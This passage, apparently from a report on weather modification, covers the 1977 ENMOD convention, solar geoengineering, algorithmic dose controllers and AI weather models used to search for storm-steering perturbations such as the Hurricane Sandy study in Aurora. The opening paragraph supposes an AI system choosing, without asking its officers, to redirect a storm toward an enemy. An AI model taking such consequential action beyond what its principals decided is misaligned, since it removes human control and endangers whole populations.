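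The result is the same if an AI system diverts the storm while pursuing a harmless goal, such as reducing damage along one stretch of coast. The system cannot be a party to the convention, so its conduct matters only through the state that uses it or has jurisdiction over the people who run it. If none of them wished the neighbor harm, the convention doesn't apply, even if the system's forecasts showed the storm landing there. If a military used the system to find a way to hurt an enemy and approved a plan to redirect a storm, that would be hostile use by the state. The convention is unclear if officers set only a general goal of weakening the enemy and the system chose the storm without asking them, because the goal was hostile but no person deliberately decided to manipulate nature.

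### Complaints and proof

If a party suspects a violation and requests a Consultative Committee of Experts, the UN secretary-general must convene one within a month. Any party may appoint an expert. The committee reports its findings of fact to all parties, including every view its members present, but it cannot vote on matters of substance. Critics of the seeders at Rapid City and in Texas had no comparable body. But if the experts disagreed about what had caused a flood, the committee would report the disagreement without settling it.

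A party can also complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. The other parties must cooperate with an investigation and help any country that the council finds was harmed. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct.

The convention does not provide for routine inspections. The experts may request information from governments, but they cannot enter an airbase or seize its records. If they had asked for the flight logs of the planes that seeded Laos, they would have received reports of weather reconnaissance. Hostile purpose would be even harder to prove, because officials who planned an attack would keep their reasons secret. Chatham House considers intent the most ambiguous part of the convention.

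### A cheap promise

The best defense of the convention is that it established a norm before any country had a weapon worth keeping. Governments gave up little, because the main example of such a weapon had barely worked, and the US Senate consented to ratification by 98 votes to none in 1979. A country that could already steer storms would have had much more to lose by agreeing to a ban. Taubenfeld preferred stricter rules, and he made the same point about those.

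Nobody can tell how much the norm has restrained governments, because they have had little reason to use weather as a weapon when they can't reliably control it. Taubenfeld also warned that a narrow treaty might lead people to think the main danger had passed. Efforts to clarify or remove the thresholds have failed. Jarose argues instead in *A Sleeping Giant* that a careful reading of Article II could give the environment stronger protection from intentional damage by states. Even on that reading, the ban would not cover unintended damage.

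The convention had 78 parties in 2025, and another 16 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. At the second, they agreed that hostile use of herbicides, which the United States had also sprayed in Vietnam, can count as environmental modification if it meets the treaty's other conditions. In 2013 the secretary-general asked whether the parties wanted a third conference, but fewer than the required ten said yes. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), in *ENMOD*, report that in October 2024 Nigeria and the member states of the European Union pledged to consider joining. For the EU, the pledge concerns members that are not yet parties.

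The main international guidance on peaceful weather modification is a set of provisions for cooperation between states, rather than a treaty. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) prepared them with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and adopted them in 1980. Under these provisions, governments should assess in advance any activity likely to affect areas outside their borders, and notify and consult the countries concerned. They should also share records through the WMO and avoid damaging the environment of other states.

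The provisions would apply to a government that wanted to push a hurricane off its coast for its own protection, a case the convention leaves out. A neighboring country should learn of the plan and have a chance to object before the planes take off. But the provisions are not binding, and they do not require the neighbor's consent. Governments had resisted even a duty to inform. At the UN environment conference in Stockholm in 1972, while American planes were still seeding clouds over Southeast Asia, US defense officials opposed a draft requirement to report such activities to other governments. According to Pell, they wanted it to apply only "whenever feasible".

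## Solar geoengineering, an intervention on the whole planet

Solar geoengineering would reflect sunlight away from the Earth. It would change the flow of energy through the whole atmosphere, probably for centuries, according to the National Research Council. A government that tried it would have to notify every other country, whereas one that seeds clouds near a border may have only one neighbor to notify. The best-studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, about 20 kilometers up. Nobody has tried it on a scale that could affect the climate, so the evidence comes mainly from computer models and volcanic eruptions.

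### How the particles cool

The planes would most likely carry sulfur dioxide. Over several weeks the gas turns into sulfuric acid, which condenses with water into droplets less than a thousandth of a millimeter across. The droplets scatter some sunlight back to space. In the lower atmosphere, rain would wash them out within a week or so. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so they stay up for a year or two.

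The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter. Reflecting 1% of that would remove 2.4 watts, more than half of the extra energy that a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap. In *How to Cool a Warming Planet*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who has worked on a climate simulator, estimates that this would cool the planet by around 1 °C. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) estimates that 1 °C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year. If each plane carried 20 tons, this would require roughly 1,100 to 2,200 flights a day.

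Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, put about 18 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere in June 1991, and the Earth's surface was about half a degree cooler the next year. Steady injection should cool the surface more, because Pinatubo's particles were mostly gone before the oceans had time to respond. But with steady injection, each additional ton cools less than the one before, because new acid condenses on existing droplets, and the larger droplets reflect less sunlight per ton and fall sooner.

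### Less rain, and in different places

Carbon dioxide warms the surface, which increases evaporation and rain, but it also traps heat within the air itself, which slightly suppresses rain. Reflecting sunlight reverses the surface warming but does not stop carbon dioxide from suppressing rain in this second way. If injection brought the global temperature back to an earlier level, global rainfall would therefore end up below its earlier level. In the year after Pinatubo erupted, rainfall over land and global river flow both dropped sharply.

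The location of the particles matters as well as the amount. The tropical rain belt tends to move toward the warmer hemisphere, so particles that cool only the Northern Hemisphere push it south, away from the Sahel, the dry region below the Sahara. Jim Haywood and colleagues reported in 2013 that three of the four driest Sahel summers between 1900 and 2010 followed large eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere. Four summers are a small sample, and the Sahel has had droughts for other reasons, but climate simulations with particles injected only in the north show the same shift.

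Injection in both hemispheres avoids most of that shift. The Royal Society concludes that it could still worsen some regional changes in rainfall, and that nobody can say which regions would suffer. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, report that large-scale dimming of the sun would probably reduce rain in monsoon regions, though some of the research behind this covers dimming in general rather than particles in the stratosphere. Injection would also not directly reduce the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic.

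### What happens when injection stops

The particles fall out within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If injection stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return, an effect known as termination shock. The Royal Society estimates that at least half of the masked warming would reappear within the first decade, and that the climate would be close to its unmodified state after one or two decades. If *M* is the masked warming and *g* is the warming per decade that greenhouse gases would cause anyway, the first decade would bring at least

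M / 2 + g

The recent value of *g*, the warming per decade, is about 0.27 °C. If solar geoengineering that masked 1 °C of warming suddenly stopped, the planet would therefore warm by at least 0.77 °C in ten years, almost three times the current rate. Forests and coral reefs can't move or adapt that quickly.

Stopping injection is not always dangerous. If crews resumed within several months, the remaining particles and the slow response of the oceans would prevent most of the warming. A program that masked only 0.1 °C could end overnight, because stopping it would add about 0.05 °C of warming in the first decade. The Royal Society puts the danger point at about 0.4 °C of masking, above which a sudden stop would cause faster warming than in recent decades. A larger program would have to wind down slowly. Removing 1 °C of masking at 0.1 °C per decade would take a century, and the planet would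 warm by more than 0.1 °C per decade unless greenhouse gas emissions had nearly ended by then.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is avoidable, because several countries could keep spare planes and any one of them could restart the injection. That would protect against a crash, a strike or a change of government in one country. Tang and Kemp are more worried about disasters that affect many countries at once. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 could disrupt electricity for months or years, too long for a restart to help. The extra warming would then arrive while countries were struggling to recover.

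Aerosol injection is therefore easy to undo at first but becomes harder as it masks more warming. Once a program masked 1 °C of warming, nobody could end it quickly without causing unacceptable harm. Cloud seeding creates no such dependence, since a state that stops seeding gets its ordinary weather back with the next storm.

### A test large enough to see

A small trial can show how the droplets form, how fast they grow and how they affect ozone, but not how the climate would respond, because the response would be far smaller than natural variability. The Royal Society cites a calculation that a three-month experiment in the tropics would need three times the effect of the Pinatubo eruption for satellites to confidently detect the change in reflected sunlight.

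A longer experiment could be gentler, but it would take years to give a result. The formula used earlier for rainfall gives a rough idea of how many. The global average temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year once the long-term warming is removed. With that as the standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting the cooling would take the following number of years with injection, and as many without it:

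| Cooling | Sulfur dioxide per year | Years of injection | Total sulfur dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 °C | 0.4–0.8 million tons | 63 | 25–50 million tons |
| 0.1 °C | 0.8–1.6 million tons | 16 | 13–26 million tons |
| 0.2 °C | 1.6–3.2 million tons | 4 | 6–13 million tons |

These figures are optimistic. They are based on the assumptions that each year is independent, although one warm year often follows another, and that scientists know exactly how much greenhouse gases would have warmed the planet in the meantime. They also leave out the few years that the surface takes to cool. Even with these assumptions, a test that cooled the planet by 0.1 °C would last 16 years and use about as much sulfur dioxide as Pinatubo released, which most people would call deployment. Ng proposes starting with experiments that cool the planet by much less than 0.1 °C. These would be easy to stop, as Ng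 argues, but they would reveal almost nothing about the climate's response.

Shipping companies have already run an unplanned test of the reverse of solar geoengineering. Sulfur in ship fuel had been brightening clouds over the oceans, and international rules have cut it since 2020. In one climate model, the change added 0.13 watts per square meter to the Earth's energy balance, an effect so small that it would take about 30 years to detect.

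Regional effects are even harder to detect. The Royal Society shows four simulations of temperature in Beijing that have the same greenhouse gases and the same injection, starting in the mid-2030s, and differ only in natural variability. Over ten-year periods, some show warming and others cooling, both before and after injection starts. A resident could reasonably conclude after a decade of warming that the program had failed, or might give it too much credit after a cool decade. Rainfall varies even more than temperature, so after a failed monsoon, neither the country that did the injection nor the country that lost its crops could show what would have happened without it.

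### Letting an algorithm set the dose

Nobody knows in advance how much sulfur dioxide would be needed, so researchers have simulated programs that adjust the amount in response to temperature. In 2017 Ben Kravitz and colleagues published the first simulations in which an algorithm controlled injection at several latitudes to meet several temperature goals at once. The simulated injections began in 2020, in a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. Each simulated year, the algorithm adjusted the injection at 30° and 15° north and south based on the temperatures. The goals were to keep the planet's average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles at their 2020 levels.

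Such an algorithm is a feedback controller. In simplified form, it sets each year's injection as

planned amount + a × (latest error) + b × (sum of all errors so far)

An error is the gap between the measured temperature and the goal, and *a* and *b* set how strongly the controller reacts. The last term corrects a bad initial plan. If the planet stays slightly too warm, the errors add up and the injection keeps rising until the gap closes.

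The controller met all three goals through 2099, mostly by injecting sulfur dioxide at 30° north and south. In the final year it injected 51 million tons, nearly three times what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991. Because the goals were annual averages, summers became too cool and winters stayed too warm. Rainfall, which was not among the goals, fell below its 2020 level.

Lawrence Jackson and colleagues had tried a harder version in 2015. They treated one simulation as the real world, gave the controller imperfect observations of it, and did not let the controller compare the results with a simulation without injections. In the simulation, the controller adjusted injections over the Arctic each year from 2018 and restored the sea ice by 2043. But natural variability made side effects elsewhere difficult to detect, so the controller could restore the ice without anyone knowing whether the injections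 were harming people outside the Arctic.

Both studies depend on measurements that may not be available. The Royal Society warns of coming gaps in satellite observations of the stratosphere, and some missions that measure the Earth's energy balance have no guaranteed successor in the 2030s. The Royal Society also notes that some controllers use information about how their model responds to injection, which no one has for the real Earth. The controller chooses quite different latitudes in different models. A controller that adjusts once a year would also be too slow to respond to a large eruption. Tang and Kemp cite research suggesting that operators should cut injection within weeks of an eruption, and perhaps increase it in the hemisphere opposite the volcano.

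In *AI for Climate Stabilization*, a preprint dated August 20, Hughes (2026) goes much further and calls AI the "core operating system" for stabilizing the planet's climate. Hughes envisions fast AI climate models and automatic control replacing much of today's slower modeling, with AI also managing power grids and tracking carbon removal. For solar geoengineering, Hughes proposes AI "guardrails" that balance several goals. According to the abstract, these reduce the distortion of rainfall and other parts of the water cycle by 65%, but it gives no baseline for that figure, and no one has shown such a reduction outside a model.

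Hughes also proposes "autonomous radiative forcing caps", which would automatically limit how much energy the program reflects. A cap sensibly protects against termination shock because it limits the warming that could return. But sharply lowering the cap in an established program would itself cause a partial termination shock, so an automatic shutdown might be the most dangerous safeguard.

None of these systems can legitimately choose its own goals. Software could calculate how much sulfur dioxide a chosen temperature required, but choosing the temperature would remain a political decision. Kravitz and colleagues chose the temperatures of 2020. Russia might prefer a warmer planet, and a low-lying island state a cooler one. Their simulations also have only one controller, whose instructions everyone follows for 80 years. In reality, one government could order more cooling while another tried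 to stop the planes.

### The case for and against

The argument for considering solar geoengineering starts from the weakness of current climate policies, which the UN Environment Programme projects will lead to peak warming of about 3.1 °C this century. The Royal Society finds that solar geoengineering is the only known method that could begin to lower temperatures within years, and that a globally coordinated program could reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rain. It would also be cheap, with a likely cost "in the low 10s of billions of dollars a year" according to Keith Shine, who led the study and was quoted in Sky News' *Reflecting sunlight into space could 'buy time' against global warming* (2025). Ng believes the risks would be much lower than those of runaway climate change.

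Critics reply that such comparisons assume a well-run program. Tang and Kemp don't expect limited use of the particles to cause a global catastrophe on its own, but they worry that avoiding the worst outcomes would require nearly perfect governance for decades. Many modeling studies assume careful use, such as masking only half of the warming, but countries acting without coordination might cool the planet too much. The disagreement is therefore less about the physics than about whether to compare a warmer world with the program in the models or with the one governments would probably run.

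A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment adds that the prospect of a cheap remedy could delay cuts in emissions. It cites carbon capture and storage, which companies promoted as a solution for years with poor results. This precedent suggests that a promised remedy can delay cuts, but emissions might have stayed high anyway. If solar geoengineering did cause a delay, a program would have to mask more warming, and stopping it would be more dangerous. The Royal Society shares part of this concern and says that solar geoengineering should at best supplement emission cuts.

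People who agree that the risks are poorly understood still disagree about research. In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues called for an international non-use agreement that would rule out public funding, outdoor experiments and patents as well as deployment. They feared that research would create momentum toward use. Supporters of research answer that a government facing a disaster might act anyway, with less knowledge. That is a good argument for studying particles and ozone, but a weaker one for studying regional rainfall, because much of the uncertainty about rainfall would remain until someone had run a program for years.

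### Canceled experiments and two companies

Public opposition has stopped even experiments that posed almost no physical risk. In 2012 British researchers canceled a plan to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometer above the ground. They cited the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by people involved in the project. Harvard University scientists planned to release up to about two kilograms of particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. A first flight in Sweden in 2021 would have tested only the equipment, but the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted them. The project's advisory committee recommended a halt, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

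That same year, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They were studying marine cloud brightening, which would use sea salt to make low clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. City officials, who said they had learned of the experiment from the press, ordered it to stop. The city's consultants found no significant health risk, but the city council, like the decision-makers in the San Luis Valley, did not need proof of harm and voted against letting the experiment resume.

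Private companies have been less cautious. In April 2022 Luke Iseman, who later co-founded the startup Make Sunsets, released two balloons carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico. He had no permission and no instruments to show whether the gas reached the stratosphere. The company then began selling "cooling credits". A few grams can't measurably cool anything, so customers were paying for an effect that nobody could verify. After press coverage, Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, noting that nobody had notified it or obtained its consent. Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada, and in 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them.

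Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, has much larger ambitions. It is developing its own reflective particle and announced $60 million in new funding in October 2025. It says it will deploy the particles only for governments. But investors will earn a return only if governments buy the technology, and outside scientists have criticized the company's secrecy. Cloud seeding has had the same problem since the 1950s, when the people selling a program also held most of the information about it.

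### What governments have and have not decided

The most specific international decision comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with nearly 200 parties. In 2010 the parties agreed on guidance that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place without an adequate scientific basis and a proper assessment of the risks. The guidance allows small-scale research in controlled settings. It is not binding, because the decision only "invites" governments to consider it, according to the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* page. In a later decision, reproduced on the UN treaty portal InforMEA, the parties noted that very few of them had reported what they were doing to follow the guidance.

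In November 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed the guidance and urged governments to implement it. *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), by ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, treats this as strengthening a ban. Hassan, who attended the talks, says more cautiously in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (2024) that the convention discourages large-scale geoengineering. Hassan's description fits the legal text better, although Mexico's government cited the convention when it announced its ban. The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) does not include geoengineering among the scientific topics it highlights.

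The London Protocol, which regulates dumping at sea, covers even less of the subject. In 2013 its parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, but too few countries had accepted it by 2025 for it to take effect. The amendment lists only ocean fertilization, which means adding nutrients to seawater so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide. The parties have since begun to examine marine cloud brightening. The amendment does not cover planes that release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere.

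At the UN Environment Assembly, Switzerland proposed an international assessment of geoengineering in 2019 and an expert group on solar geoengineering in 2024. It withdrew both proposals when countries could not agree. In 2024, African countries wanted a commitment not to use the technology, while others wanted more research. Maciej Bukowski, writing for the policy institute CEPA, concludes that international law leaves most solar geoengineering unregulated. The 1977 treaty bans only hostile use, and the United States, where Make Sunsets launches its balloons, has never joined the biodiversity convention.

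## AI weather models that design interventions

A solar geoengineering program would have to reflect sunlight for decades. Ross Hoffman, an atmospheric scientist, hoped to change the weather with much less effort, by using the atmosphere's sensitivity to small changes to turn a hurricane away from a city. According to Time, he had the idea in 1977, when he learned about chaos theory as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Finding where to make such a change can take a great many forecasts. AI weather models produce forecasts much faster than models that solve the equations of physics, and researchers have begun to use them for the search.

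### Hoffman's simulated hurricanes

With NASA funding, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, tried the idea on simulations of Iniki and Andrew, two hurricanes of 1992. They adapted a method that forecasters use routinely. It normally finds the smallest change to a model's starting state that brings the model into line with recent observations. Hoffman and colleagues made it minimize this sum instead:

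J = J₀ + λ × J_d

Here J₀ is the size of the change to the starting state, J_d is the wind damage a few hours later, and λ is the weight given to that damage. Winds below 25 meters per second (56 miles per hour) add nothing to J_d.

In the Hurricane Iniki experiment, Hoffman and colleagues changed only the temperature and counted the damage six hours later. By then the surface winds had dropped to about the damage threshold or below, but they soon strengthened rapidly. In the Hurricane Andrew experiment, the storm also recovered as soon as the period for counting damage ended. The method met the goal the researchers had set, but a city would need protection beyond the hours they counted.

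They called the energy required "enormous". It fell by more than half when they halved the spacing of the model's grid, so they hoped to use finer models to find perturbations that needed less energy. They suggested that the energy could eventually come from satellites that collect solar power and beam it down as microwaves to heat the air. One satellite might supply 6 gigawatts.

They also described a difficulty that better satellites would not remove. A small perturbation has to come early because it needs time to grow, but the earlier it comes, the harder it is to predict where the storm will end up.

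### Steering Lorenz's equations

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) studied the problem in a much simpler system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. The solution traces a path shaped like a butterfly's wings, circling in one wing and crossing to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it in one wing.

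One run of the equations stood in for nature. A separate forecasting system received only noisy measurements of that run, once every eight time steps. After each measurement, it made three forecasts from slightly different starting points, each about 300 steps long. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the system perturbed the nature run at each of the next seven steps. It chose the direction of the perturbation by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that did not.

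Perturbations of size 0.05 kept nature in one wing for 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 runs. Perturbations of 0.02 were too weak and worked in only 2 runs. Perturbations of 0.5 worked in only 21 runs, partly because large perturbations did harm when the forecasts were false alarms. Miyoshi and Sun also found that perturbations in randomly chosen directions were ineffective.

A perturbation of 0.05 is less than 4% of the typical measurement error but about 9% of the distance the system moves in one step, and the controller applied such perturbations repeatedly. The forecasts used the same equations as the simulated nature they were predicting, an advantage no weather forecaster has. Miyoshi and Sun warned that one wing of the attractor may not be better in every respect, and that any real use would need social, ethical and legal agreement.

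Later studies moved to somewhat richer systems. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small perturbations to avoid extreme events in a larger set of equations. In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2025) added seasons and random noise to a simple model of the jet stream and the eddies around it. Their controller intervened when the system became unusually unstable or seemed likely to enter a dangerous state. Miyoshi's *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (May 2026) presented a theory of control beyond the limit of predictability, but the demonstration still used Lorenz's three equations.

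### Searching for less rain

Goal 8 of Japan's national Moonshot research program is to demonstrate by 2050 that weather modification is feasible, according to *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, an essay in *PLOS Water* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026). Moonshot has funded at least two computer searches for ways to reduce heavy rain.

*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2025) compared four optimizers, programs that search for the best choice, using a physics-based model of the weather around Japan on July 15, 2007. Each optimizer proposed a place and a change in the wind there. The model calculated how much rain would fall in a target area over the next six hours, and the optimizer used the result to choose its next attempt, up to 300 times. Bayesian optimization, which estimates from past attempts how untried ones would turn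 out, performed best.

Higuchi and colleagues found that changing the wind in a single grid cell, 20 kilometers wide, made almost no difference, so they had to change it over a block 100 kilometers on each side. If the model's momentum values are per cubic meter of air, as is usual, the limit they set allowed wind changes of about 17 meters per second near the ground. When the limit was 50 percent higher, the simulation sometimes failed. They did not specify how the air would be moved, and they acknowledged that it was uncertain whether anyone could do it.

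In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to search for changes in temperature and wind that would reduce rain over the following 12 hours. They tested 219 cases of extreme rain from 2022. When the search adjusted the atmosphere directly, the forecast rain in the target area dropped by 95%. In some cases it vanished without any increase in neighboring areas. Ueyama and colleagues judged this unrealistic, since the search had found weaknesses in GenCast rather than a way to stop rain.

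They then used GenCast, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and refines it in steps until it resembles real weather. At each step, they nudged the forecast slightly toward less rain, so that the later steps would pull it back toward plausible weather. This reduced the rain by 31 to 85%, depending on how hard they nudged. Some of the rain moved to neighboring areas, and the forecasts in which this happened were more plausible.

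Nobody can check such a forecast against observations, because nobody has made the change in the real atmosphere. Ueyama and colleagues instead tested their perturbations in GraphCast, another AI model. The predicted rain decreased in examples from India and Brazil, but only partly in one from Japan. This is useful evidence, although both models learned from the same record of past weather and may share some of its gaps. A test in a physics-based model would be more rigorous, as Ueyama and colleagues say, but they have not yet done one.

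### Hurricane Sandy in Aurora

In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy turned west from the Atlantic and struck New Jersey. It killed 233 people and caused $65 billion in damage. In *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, Qin Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a perturbation a week earlier could have sent it elsewhere. They used Aurora, a neural network from Microsoft that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to seven days.

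To find sensitive places, they calculated how quickly neighboring parcels of air would drift apart. They took the winds about 5.5 kilometers up, a height at which the flow steers hurricanes, and held those winds fixed. Then they let about 22,000 imaginary parcels drift for 48 hours. If two neighbors start a distance δ₀ apart, their distance after *t* days is roughly

δ = δ₀ × e^(Λt)

The growth rate Λ is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Huang and colleagues kept the 15% of places with the highest values, dropped those less than 500 or more than 1,500 kilometers from Sandy, and chose sites spaced apart from the rest. This left three sites with rates of 1.47 to 1.62 per day, so neighboring parcels there would be 19 to 26 times farther apart after two days. Their coordinates put one site in southern Guatemala, one near the coast of western Panama and one over the Pacific south of Panama.

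Within 300 kilometers of each site, wherever the relative humidity was above 75%, they assumed that cloud seeding turned about half the water vapor into ice. Vapor releases heat when it becomes ice. If each kilogram of air loses *q* kilograms of vapor this way, it warms by

ΔT = L × q / c

where *L* is 2.835 million joules per kilogram and *c*, the heat capacity of air, is 1,004 joules per kilogram per degree. Removing 7.4 grams of vapor therefore warms a kilogram of air by 21 °C.

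| Approximate height | Warming | Vapor removed per kg of air | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 km | 21.0 °C | 7.4 g | 86% → 17% |
| 1.5 km | 17.0 °C | 6.0 g | 84% → 18% |
| 3 km | 12.7 °C | 4.5 g | 86% → 18% |

They made this change only at the start, then let Aurora run. After five days the perturbed storm was only about 36 kilometers from its position in the unperturbed forecast. Sandy then reached the part of the Atlantic where a slight difference in position determined whether a dip in the jet stream would draw it toward New Jersey. The perturbed storm turned southeast, and by the seventh day the gap had grown to 361 kilometers.

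| Experiment | Change in position after seven days |
|---|---|
| Three sites from the sensitivity map | 361 km |
| Random sites, average of five sets | 98 km (range 30–135) |
| The Guatemala site alone | 206 km |
| Three mapped sites, radius 100 km | 18 km |
| Three mapped sites, one-sixth of the freezing efficiency | 9 km |
| Best of 25 single sites in the Pacific | 325 km |
| Three Pacific sites at 165° west | 508 km |

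The mapped sites beat the random ones by a factor of 3.7. Five random sets are few, but none came close to 361 kilometers, and the best of them happened to include a site very close to the mapped one in Guatemala. Huang and colleagues used the same seeding rules for every set, but this didn't guarantee the same amount of heat. A random circle in drier air had fewer cells above 75% humidity and so received a weaker perturbation. Part of the advantage may therefore come from choosing humid places. The map also shows only where a perturbation might matter, and learning which way the storm goes still requires running the forecast.

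The Pacific perturbations acted over a much longer distance. Huang and colleagues warmed broad patches of air by up to 2.5 °C, which set off large waves in the jet stream in Aurora. The waves traveled about 8,000 kilometers east in 90 hours and reached the western Atlantic shortly before Sandy did. Warming three patches at 165° west moved the storm by 508 kilometers, and simulated cloud seeding at the same sites moved it by 579. The seeding had the larger effect only on the last day. At six days it had moved the storm by 113 kilometers, compared with 237 for the warm patches.

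In the Pacific, the sites favored by the sensitivity map moved Sandy by 100 kilometers, less than the average of 168 for the 25 sites in the survey. A second method, which looked for places where jet stream waves start, produced a shift of 136 kilometers. Huang and colleagues identified the line at 165° west only after seeing the survey results, then tested it on the same storm from the same starting time. Their explanation, that waves from there arrive at the right moment, is physically reasonable. But picking the best of many candidates tends to exaggerate the benefit, and a fair test would require a different storm.

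### How small the perturbations were

The title of the Sandy study calls the perturbations small. The heat they add is the mass of the affected air times its heat capacity times the warming. Suppose that each of the three heights stands for the layer of air around it. A column one meter square then contains about 760 kilograms of air in the lowest layer, 1,150 in the middle one and 1,270 in the highest. Heating them by the amounts in the table takes about 52 million joules. The three circles overlap slightly and cover about 770,000 square kilometers, more than the area of Texas. If every cell was humid enough to qualify, the total is

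5.2 × 10⁷ J/m² × 7.7 × 10¹¹ m² ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ J

The world uses that much energy in a little over three weeks, and the clouds of an average hurricane release close to that much heat in a day. One of Hoffman's 6-gigawatt satellites would need about 210 years to supply it. The same method gives about 10²⁰ joules for the three warm patches in the Pacific, more than twice as much.

Cloud seeders would not have to supply this heat, because the vapor releases it as it turns to ice. But they would have to turn about 14 billion tons of vapor into ice at once, some 40,000 times the extra snow in the best of the three Idaho estimates. Silver iodide cannot do this at the heights in question, because it needs temperatures of −4 °C or colder and the air over Central America is above freezing up to about 5 kilometers. Huang and colleagues also tried heating air at about 3, 5.5 and 9 kilometers, and the upper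 two levels are cold enough for silver iodide. But heating all three levels moved Sandy by 323 kilometers, compared with 303 kilometers for the 3-kilometer level alone.

They write that the heating exceeds anything cloud seeders can do now, and that their experiments are a theoretical sensitivity study, not a plan for modifying storms. When they lowered the share of vapor that freezes from 60% to a "near-realistic" 10%, the change in Sandy's position fell to 9 kilometers. Even that run was far from realistic. It kept the 300-kilometer circles, each covering about 280,000 square kilometers, whereas real operations cover 1,000 to 10,000. It also added as much heat as the energy the world uses in four days.

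The response is uneven because of the fork in Sandy's path. Perturbations that shifted the storm far enough before it reached the fork had a large effect, and weaker ones had almost none. Huang and colleagues suggest that seeders might get past this threshold with repeated smaller perturbations over the first three days, choosing new sites each time. Miyoshi and Sun's controller succeeded in a similar way, but it had frequent measurements and the correct equations, so each perturbation could build on the last. Nobody has shown that repeated perturbations to a hurricane would add up instead of canceling out.

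### Predicting a storm and changing it

The AI weather model Aurora forecasts hurricane tracks well, but it may not correctly predict what an intervention would do. Such models learn from past weather, in which temperature, wind and pressure change together. For example, a large patch of warm air usually comes with certain winds. If an intervention adds the warmth without changing the winds, the model may respond as if the usual winds were there too.

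The Sandy experiment also used conditions far outside those of past weather. In it, humid air 800 meters above Central America suddenly became hotter than 40 °C and as dry as desert air. Real air heated that strongly beneath a much cooler layer would begin to overturn violently well before the end of Aurora's first six-hour step. Aurora does not enforce physical conservation laws, so energy added over Guatemala could disappear or multiply in the forecast before reaching New Jersey. Microsoft also trained Aurora on weather from years that included Sandy, so the model may forecast this storm better than it would a new one. Huang and colleagues therefore present the study as a demonstration of a method.

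There is better evidence that AI models can find sensitive patterns. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used the AI model FuXi to study 12 cyclones that were not in its training data. They searched for the starting changes in wind and temperature that would most alter the weather around each cyclone five days later. These changes grew more than random ones of the same size, both in FuXi and in a physics-based model. Typhoon Chanthu ended up more than 1,400 kilometers off its original course in both models.

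This shows that an AI model can be right about more than the weather it was trained to predict, but it gives limited support to the Sandy result. Pu and colleagues left out changes in moisture, which is central to cloud seeding, because AI models still have difficulty with processes that involve it. Their changes were also about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of current weather, so they were much milder than sudden heating by 21 °C.

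If a pattern no larger than ordinary error can move a typhoon by 1,400 kilometers, as in the Chanthu result, unknown errors in the starting state might also overwhelm or redirect a perturbation meant to steer a storm. Real errors are unlikely to match the worst pattern, so they usually move a storm less. Still, FuXi's five-day forecasts for the 12 cyclones were off by an average of 272 kilometers. The perturbation in the main Sandy run had moved the storm by only 36 kilometers after five days, and the storm's later track depended on which side of the fork it was on.

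### Forecasts with and without the perturbation

Huang, Liu and Lall propose to establish what an intervention did by running large sets of forecasts with and without it. The forecasts without it would describe what would have happened otherwise, which nobody could observe in earlier disputes over seeding. If a hurricane reaches New Jersey in 700 of 1,000 forecasts without the intervention but only 300 of 1,000 with it, the intervention has lowered the modeled risk from 70% to 30%.

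The same forecasts could also support a claim for damages. Suppose that 20 of the unperturbed forecasts and 100 of the perturbed ones bring the storm to Massachusetts, and it then strikes there. By the formula used earlier for floods after seeding, the probability that the perturbation caused the strike is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%. Few people who blamed cloud seeders for their losses have had evidence that strong. The operator would also find it hard to dispute the forecasts after citing them to take credit in New Jersey.

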